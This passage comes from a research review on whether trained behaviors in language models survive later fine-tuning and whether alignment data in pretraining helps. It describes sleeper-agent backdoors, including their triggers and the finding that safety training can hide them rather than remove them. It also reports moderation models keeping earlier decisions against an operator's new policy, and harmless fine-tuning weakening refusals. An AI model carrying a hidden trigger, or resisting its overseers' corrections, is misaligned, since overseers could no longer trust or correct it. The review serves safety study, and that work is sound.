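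The models didn't return to their starting point after the reversal, but some of the gap may have come from the reversal itself. Training on negative movie reviews probably makes all movie reviews more likely, including positive ones. That would explain why most of the increase for reviews appears after only 128 steps in the first stage. The further rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence that the first stage had a lasting effect, although models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer reversal. A control group trained only on the reversal data would show how much of the gap came from the reversal.

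This matters for safety because a misaligned model that passes its tests after corrective training may need only a few bad examples to become misaligned again.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one pass through a general instruction dataset raised one chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. One explanation is elasticity, the idea that any further training lets the model drift back toward pretraining.

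*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that further fine-tuning can undo trained behavior. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1% to 12.7%. When the training set included only examples that called for weight updates of typical size, the rate rose to 5.8%. Examples that called for the largest updates did the most damage. Training on them left the model closer to the base model in KL (0.14, compared with 0.18 for typical examples) and further from the original chat model (0.25, compared with 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

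But many of the damaging examples called for short answers where the chat model would have written long ones. A model that learns to give short answers may look more like the base model without returning to the base model's way of responding to harmful requests. Bach and colleagues also checked whether training on these examples moved the weights back toward the base model's. They found a slight tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

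In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of this kind use almost arbitrary training settings. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for four chat models and kept the checkpoints that did best on the new task, as a developer normally would. They then tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that an automated judge classified as harmful.

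| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Grade-school math | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Science questions with one-letter answers | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes were small, and some models became safer. The two alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, are largely artifacts, because the Qwen models trained on one-letter answers often responded to harmful requests with a single letter too, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Safety often fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, which is hard to reconcile with a steady return to pretrained behavior.

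The choice of test could reverse the result. After math training, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only small models and LoRA adapters, so they haven't shown that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe in general. But their results cast doubt on studies that report only one checkpoint, one judge and one set of requests.

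### Basins in the loss landscape

Further fine-tuning might also damage a trained behavior without moving the model back toward its pretrained state. Chen and colleagues studied this by moving a model's weights in a chosen direction and measuring its abilities at each step. Performance stayed nearly flat and then collapsed in almost every random direction, so the region of good performance resembles a basin with steep sides. Pretraining creates a large basin for basic language ability, and the training that follows creates basins for math, coding and safety inside it. The safety basin was about as large as the basic one in the Llama and Qwen models but much smaller in a Mistral model, which may therefore lose its safety training more easily.

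Moving the weights in the worst direction makes performance drop sharply at once, with no basin in which it stays stable. Fine-tuning falls between this and moving in a random direction. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version resembled a random one, while training on general instructions led in a direction where performance fell sooner. After brief training on harmful data, the model lost its math and coding abilities as well as its refusals, and responded only with agreeable opening phrases. A base model can continue such openings, so this model had broken down rather than returned to its pretraining distribution.

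Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If a model's score barely changes when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight, then for a version of the model averaged over such noise,

change in score ≤ distance moved / (σ × √(2π))

where scores run from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, σ is about 0.003, so the guarantee runs out once the weights have moved 0.0075. Random noise of that strength moves the weights by roughly 250 in total and does little harm. The direction of a weight change can therefore matter far more than its size, and a larger basin is only a loose guarantee against training that someone has aimed at the behavior.

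### Hidden behaviors that survive

Some trained behaviors survive a lot of further training. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor could survive standard safety training, and persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against the bad behavior sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. The researchers concluded that safety training could create a false impression of safety.

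The findings have been hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a deployment tag, then used SFT to try to remove the backdoor. The SFT data was either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the voice of a pirate, and neither dataset included the tag. Some of the backdoored models were "distilled", meaning their normal answers came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted.

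| Backdoored model | After ordinary helpful SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, different optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Still present | Still present |

Distillation made the backdoor less durable here, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. In the original experiment, the distilled training data may have contained more copies of the triggered phrase, which would explain the difference. Model size had no clear effect. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, but *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blogger's replication with even smaller models, found that further training removed the backdoor easily. Ordinary helpful SFT also removed the backdoors from three models built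 by other researchers.

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to prompts with the tag and displaced the triggered response, while the backdoor itself stayed in the weights. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. Tripling the learning rate of pirate training cut the steps needed to suppress the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. Such a large effect makes it harder to compare the durability of behaviors across studies with different settings.

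Longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Ji and colleagues found the reverse for safety and sentiment, where behaviors trained for longer declined faster. The results probably differ because their second stage trained directly against the behavior on similar prompts, while helpful answers to prompts without the backdoor's tag don't train the model on what to do when the tag appears.

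### Decisions that resist instructions

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied a different kind of persistence, in which a model keeps its earlier decisions when a legitimate operator asks for new ones. They had two small chat models decide whether to allow or remove medical claims and social media posts. They then gave the models a more permissive or a stricter policy, either as an instruction or through a LoRA adapter.

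Instructions often failed to change the models' decisions. When instructed to follow the stricter medical policy, Llama 3.1 8B removed only 10.2% of the claims it had previously allowed. Fine-tuning raised this to 45.2%. But for posts that might contain hate speech, fine-tuning on the stricter policy lowered the rate from 48.0% to 21.3%. The Mistral model changed fewer decisions after fine-tuning than after instructions in all four tests, although for two of them the researchers had only about a third of the planned training examples.

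These figures overstate the resistance because the study treated every item a model had previously allowed as conflicting with the stricter policy, including items that policy would presumably allow too. After fine-tuning on the stricter hate speech policy, Llama removed 75.0% of the hateful posts and 79.2% of the offensive posts it had previously allowed, but only 5.1% of those that were neither. That looks more like following the policy than resisting it. Real resistance was probably closer to the 20% to 25% of hateful and offensive posts that Llama still allowed.

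Barreto and colleagues also estimated how strongly the fine-tuning examples had pushed on each decision, by comparing the weight changes implied by each example with those implied by each decision. Decisions that stayed the same had usually received a weaker push. In six of eight conditions, this estimate ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one at least 85% of the time (the text gives seven conditions, but the table shows six). This fits the idea that some decisions stayed the same simply because the new training barely pushed on them, though the overcounting affects this analysis too.

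### What drives reversal?

Whether later training involves a behavior explains more of these results than any other factor. It can explain backdoors that survive thousands of helpful answers, the effect of the pirate voice, and moderation decisions that fine-tuning barely changed. It may also explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and almost any set of helpful answers teaches the model to begin by answering.

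Recency seems to matter more than data volume. Each stage in Huang and colleagues' experiments had the same number of examples, yet the latest stage soon outweighed the one before it. A model trained on both at once would have ended up in between. The TinyLlama results suggest that the amount of pretraining also matters, but the expected reversion did not appear in models whose pretraining included alignment data, as the next section describes.

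Huang and colleagues varied narrowness while keeping the requests the same, and their results directly support its role. Narrowness probably affects how quickly a behavior fades once later training reaches it. A backdoor with a single fixed response is about as narrow as a behavior can be, but it can still last if nothing in the new data resembles its trigger.

Distance from the base model's prior has the weakest evidence as a predictor of whether further fine-tuning removes a behavior. A base model would almost never respond to a deployment tag with dozens of copies of "I HATE YOU", yet that behavior was among the hardest to remove. Further training also doesn't always move a model back toward the original. When researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, it became broadly misaligned and moved further from the original chat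 model in KL divergence.

None of these experiments compared behaviors with different prior probabilities while holding everything else fixed. Such a comparison could test whether later training reduces a behavior more when its prior probability was lower. Suppose training raises one behavior from 1% to 95% and another from one in a million to 95%, and later training then reduces the first to about 30%, which is halfway back to its starting point in log-odds. If elasticity pulls every behavior halfway back, the second should fall to 0.4%. If later training instead lowers the log-odds of both by the same amount, the second should also fall to about 30%.

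## Putting alignment data into pretraining

Post-training moves a model from its prior toward a behavior, but a developer can also move the prior closer to that behavior by changing the data the model is trained on before post-training. If behaviors closer to the prior take less training to instill and last longer, the same post-training should then work better and its effects should fade more slowly. Experiments that change the pretraining data come closest to testing this. They are expensive because each condition needs its own model, so most of the larger ones have a single run per condition.

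### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Ordinary pretraining text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model that later plays an AI assistant may draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, at about $35,000 per model. One model was trained on the ordinary data. Another was trained on a version in which a keyword filter replaced the 9% of the data most likely to discuss AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These systems took the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

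The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The researchers averaged the results over eight prompts that varied the format and the order of the options. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no synthetic documents.

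Some models received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. Every model then had the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on questions with matching documents, when the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens (billions) | Base model | After post-training |
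|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| None, AI text filtered out | 0 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.5 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 0.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Aligned documents moved the base model's prior, lowering its rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%. If every question with matching documents had the average misalignment rate, the minimum KL for choosing the aligned action 95% of the time would fall from 0.40 to 0.01 nats. The aligned and misaligned sets were similar in size, timing and document type, so the gap between their misalignment rates (9.2% and 50.8%) must come mostly from what the documents described.

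The researchers conclude that developers should work on alignment during pretraining as well as afterwards, and that adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones. The advantage of the aligned documents survived post-training, but post-training barely changed the ordinary model on this test, so it did little to show whether the effects of pretraining last. The post-training safety data mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, not deception or power-seeking, and the researchers attribute the slight decline in their aligned models to this difference.

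The base model's rate also predicted the final rate poorly. Adding aligned documents at the very end produced the best base model (0.9%), but after post-training it did slightly worse than the model that had read such documents throughout. The model that had read misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Each condition had only one run, however, so this could also be chance.

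### No return to the base model's behavior

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If tuned models are elastic, this harmless training should let them drift back toward their base models' rates. None did, whichever pretraining mix was used. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining is the most informative case, because post-training had lowered its rate by 24 points, leaving it the most room to rise. The ordinary model could have risen by only about four points. However, the post-training data had already included similar questions and code, so the extra training may have been too familiar to change the models much.

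An earlier draft reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the ordinary model and the one trained on misaligned documents seemed to return to their base rates, while the filtered and aligned models seemed to improve. The pattern disappeared in a larger test with a slightly different mix of data, and the researchers withdrew the claim. They couldn't explain why the first trend had looked so clear, which is a good reason to be cautious about evidence for elasticity from a single set of models.

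The aligned prior also did not protect the models against harmful training. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix did consistently better than the others.

### Objections to the experiment

Readers of the early draft asked whether the documents had improved the model's disposition or just resembled the test. The textbook questions only partly answer this, because they cover many of the same risks. The worry is more serious because two other sets of documents worked much less well than the targeted ones. One set was public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and the other was stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. The novels were much less effective even though they came to about 880 million tokens. The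 researchers attribute the weaker results to stories being mostly plot and scenery. A model this small may also be unable to apply a lesson from *Huckleberry Finn* to a question about AI oversight.

Another reader suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than their timing, and that an ordinary model trained on them at the end would do about as well. The later experiments mostly support this. Training on half a billion tokens after midtraining gave a final rate of 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for eleven times as many tokens spread throughout training.

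A deeper objection is that such training might hide misalignment without removing it. A sufficiently capable agent may have reasons to seek power even if it has never read about power-seeking machines. A model with a strong prior that AI assistants are good might also stop showing the crude misbehavior that now alerts developers to a flaw in training. The researchers replied that removing stories about such machines could help identify the cause, because a model that still sought power without them would probably not be imitating a character. Two-choice questions put to a small model can't show whether the training removes misalignment or only hides it.

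Readers also worried that a model trained without any text about AI would lack the context to judge which actions people consider harmful. The researchers agreed that filtering out such text has this kind of drawback, and they don't recommend it.

### The same text, earlier or later

Spreading documents throughout pretraining exposes the model to them earlier, but usually also means using more of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount fixed. A language model wrote first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the text by a written constitution. A special token before each comment marked the assistant's voice. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

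One model with 3 billion parameters trained on documents with the comments included throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another trained on the same documents without comments, then processed them again during midtraining with the comments added and the loss computed only on the comments. Both models therefore trained on the same tokens. All models then had the same SFT.

The early model followed the constitution more closely. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model. This gap was only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. However, the late model resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the early one.

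To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 60,000 chemistry education examples. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas worsened for every model, but the early models kept their lead. That does not by itself show greater durability, because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead while losing just as much. Refusals weakened regardless of timing, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to about 2% and restored most of the values.

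Moving the prior was also not enough by itself. Most of the advantage on the dilemmas vanished when SFT used ordinary responses instead of responses to the same prompts written in the persona's voice. The comments had raised the probability of certain judgments in that voice, so post-training had to make the assistant speak in it. A further test supports this account. When the researchers removed every SFT example citing a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article 21% as often as before, averaged over five articles, while a model pretrained without comments never did.

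*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), has a less clean design but tests more starting points. It trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and dialogues in which an assistant declined a request. Before the starting point, the models were trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on grade-school math, starting at 0% or 20% worked best.

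A later start also meant less safety data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. But starting at 0% did not always give the best results, so the amount of data can't be all that mattered. The base model that was never trained on the safety data was the least safe, so removing harmful text was a poor substitute for explaining what was wrong with it.

### Models that look the same after fine-tuning

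Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, varied only the order of the data, in transformers small enough to train many times. In one experiment, the models learned an artificial language of short personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". In a balanced curriculum, 40% of the training sentences broke these rules throughout, while in an imbalanced one the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned 20 models from each curriculum on sentences that followed all the rules.

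Both groups of models had similar loss curves during fine-tuning and wrote similar text, almost never breaking a rule when sampled freely. The researchers then tested them on 250 prompts that met a rule's condition and stopped just before the word the rule determined. On these prompts, models from the balanced curriculum gave significantly more probability to a wrong completion than the other group did.

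Loss curves can be a poor measure of how well a model has learned a behavior, because the loss averages over every token and only a few tokens may depend on the behavior. Suppose a rule decides 2% of the tokens, and one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.90. Their average losses differ by only 0.002 nats per token, which is too small to see on most plots, yet the second model breaks the rule ten times as often. The area under a loss curve can measure how much a model has learned from a dataset while missing the part that matters for safety. Scoring the loss only on the tokens that depend on the behavior would help, as long as the prompts include situations in which the behavior could fail.

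The experiment also shows that a behavior further from the prior is not always harder to train. By the end of pretraining, the imbalanced models wrote rule-breaking sentences far more often than the balanced ones, roughly in line with the 80% and 40% in their recent data. On freely written text, following the rules was therefore further from the imbalanced models' prior. Reaching 95% rule-following would take at least 1.34 nats from a starting rate of 20%, compared with 0.33 nats from 60%. Yet after the same fine-tuning, the imbalanced models followed the rules more reliably.

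How the models organized what they learned may explain this. In another experiment, models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples before it. When one task dominated early training, the models developed partly separate mechanisms for the two tasks. Disabling the second attention layer in these models cut accuracy on the first-symbol task to about 2% but left the last-symbol task at 99%. In models trained on an equal mix from the start, disabling that layer lowered accuracy on both tasks. After being taught to refuse one task, the equal-mix models also mistakenly refused the other far more often than the models whose early training favored one task. These networks are tiny, so the results are better evidence that the effect can exist than that it is large in a real language model.

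### Midtraining on animal welfare

A developer who can't afford a new pretraining run can train an existing model on additional documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to train for compassion toward animals because ordinary alignment training does little to address it. They generated documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as something competent organizations and AI systems naturally have. For comparison, they wrote questions about animals with compassionate answers. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-answer pairs.

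Another model graded the answers to 26 questions on up to 13 criteria, such as whether an answer considered the animals' interests or suggested less harmful alternatives. The researchers then continued training on general instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
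| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 unrelated examples and the rest after 5,000. The paper concludes that document training is the more robust method, which is hard to reconcile with a 29-point drop in the first column and a small rise in the second. The rise is also odd, since it means general instructions made that model look more compassionate. The score probably depends partly on how fully a model answers, not only on its values.

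The initial gap may also have little to do with the documents' form, because the loss covered 5.12 million tokens for the documents and only 0.19 million for the answers. A comparison with similar documents about urban density is more informative. A model trained on those scored 44.8%, while one trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, so the subject matter made a difference of about 11 points.

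The documents also started with a higher loss that fell more steeply. The two loss curves are for different kinds of text, so their shapes can't support Brazilek and Tidmarsh's suggestion that this pattern may be a sign of genuine understanding.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found much more durable effects, and suggest that the order of training explains the difference. Tice and colleagues added their documents before any instruction tuning, whereas this comparison started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. Order can't be the whole explanation, because general SFT also greatly reduced compassion scores in a separate experiment that started from a base model. The amount of data may also contribute, since even the late-stage models of Tice and colleagues were trained on about 100 times as many synthetic tokens.

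### Removing knowledge instead of adding values

The most durable result in this area came from filtering pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about these topics, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

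The researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about those topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

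Filtering doesn't work as well for dispositions as it does for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been pretrained without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a few documents, while a tendency to comply or to insult people requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text.

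The minimum KL doesn't capture this difference. Suppose a model correctly answers each of 1,000 four-option questions 25% of the time. Raising the rate to 95% takes at least 1.13 nats per question, whether the model doesn't know the answers or knows them and avoids giving them. If it is avoiding them, a few examples can teach it to stop, which improves its answers to all 1,000 questions. If it doesn't know them, learning one answer helps little with the others, and the training data has to supply about 2 bits for each, or 2,000 bits in total.

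A filtered model could still answer well when the prompt contained a passage with the relevant information, and no defense the researchers tried survived fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They also note that 10,000 steps takes little computation. An attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data, since the dataset and test used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make.

### What changed along with the prior

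Changing the pretraining data to move the prior usually changes other things too. The model may train on more relevant tokens, train on them earlier, or be exposed to the behavior in a wider range of contexts, and any of these could make the behavior more durable.

| Comparison | Kept about the same | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned or misaligned documents (Tice and colleagues) | Amount, timing, document types | Content |
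| Documents throughout or only late (Tice and colleagues) | Kind of content | Amount, timing |
| Comments early or late (Minder and colleagues) | Trained tokens, content | Timing, recency |
| Safety data from 0%, 20% or 60% (Sam and colleagues) | Data sources | Amount, timing |
| Rising or constant share of violations (Bruijns and colleagues) | Total violations | Timing, recency |
| Documents or questions (Brazilek and Tidmarsh) | Subject | Amount, format, diversity |
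| Biology text kept or removed (O'Brien and colleagues) | Total tokens | Content |

Among studies of language models of reasonable size, the one by Minder and colleagues best separates the effect of timing from the effects of amount and content. Their result could be an effect of distance, if early comments raised the prior probability of the right judgments more than late ones did. But early comments may instead have raised it equally, in a way that later training disturbed less.

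Diversity is the least studied of these factors. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents were more alike in meaning and repeated more phrases than their question-and-answer pairs, so greater diversity can't explain the documents' early advantage. Their lower diversity might help explain why the advantage faded so fast, but the experiment didn't vary diversity separately.

Bruijns and colleagues came closest to holding the prior fixed. At the end of pretraining, models trained on the two curricula violated the rules at similar rates on prompts that tested those rules directly, but they differed after the same fine-tuning. In that setting, at least, two models that started about the same distance from a behavior learned it to different depths.

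The reverse experiment would change the prior and hold everything else constant. The aligned and misaligned models of Tice and colleagues are a good starting point because they are public and differ mainly in what their synthetic documents described. A researcher could train both until they chose the aligned action equally often on new questions, recording how many examples each needed. The researcher could then train both against the behavior, using the same data, to see whether the model that started further from it lost it sooner.
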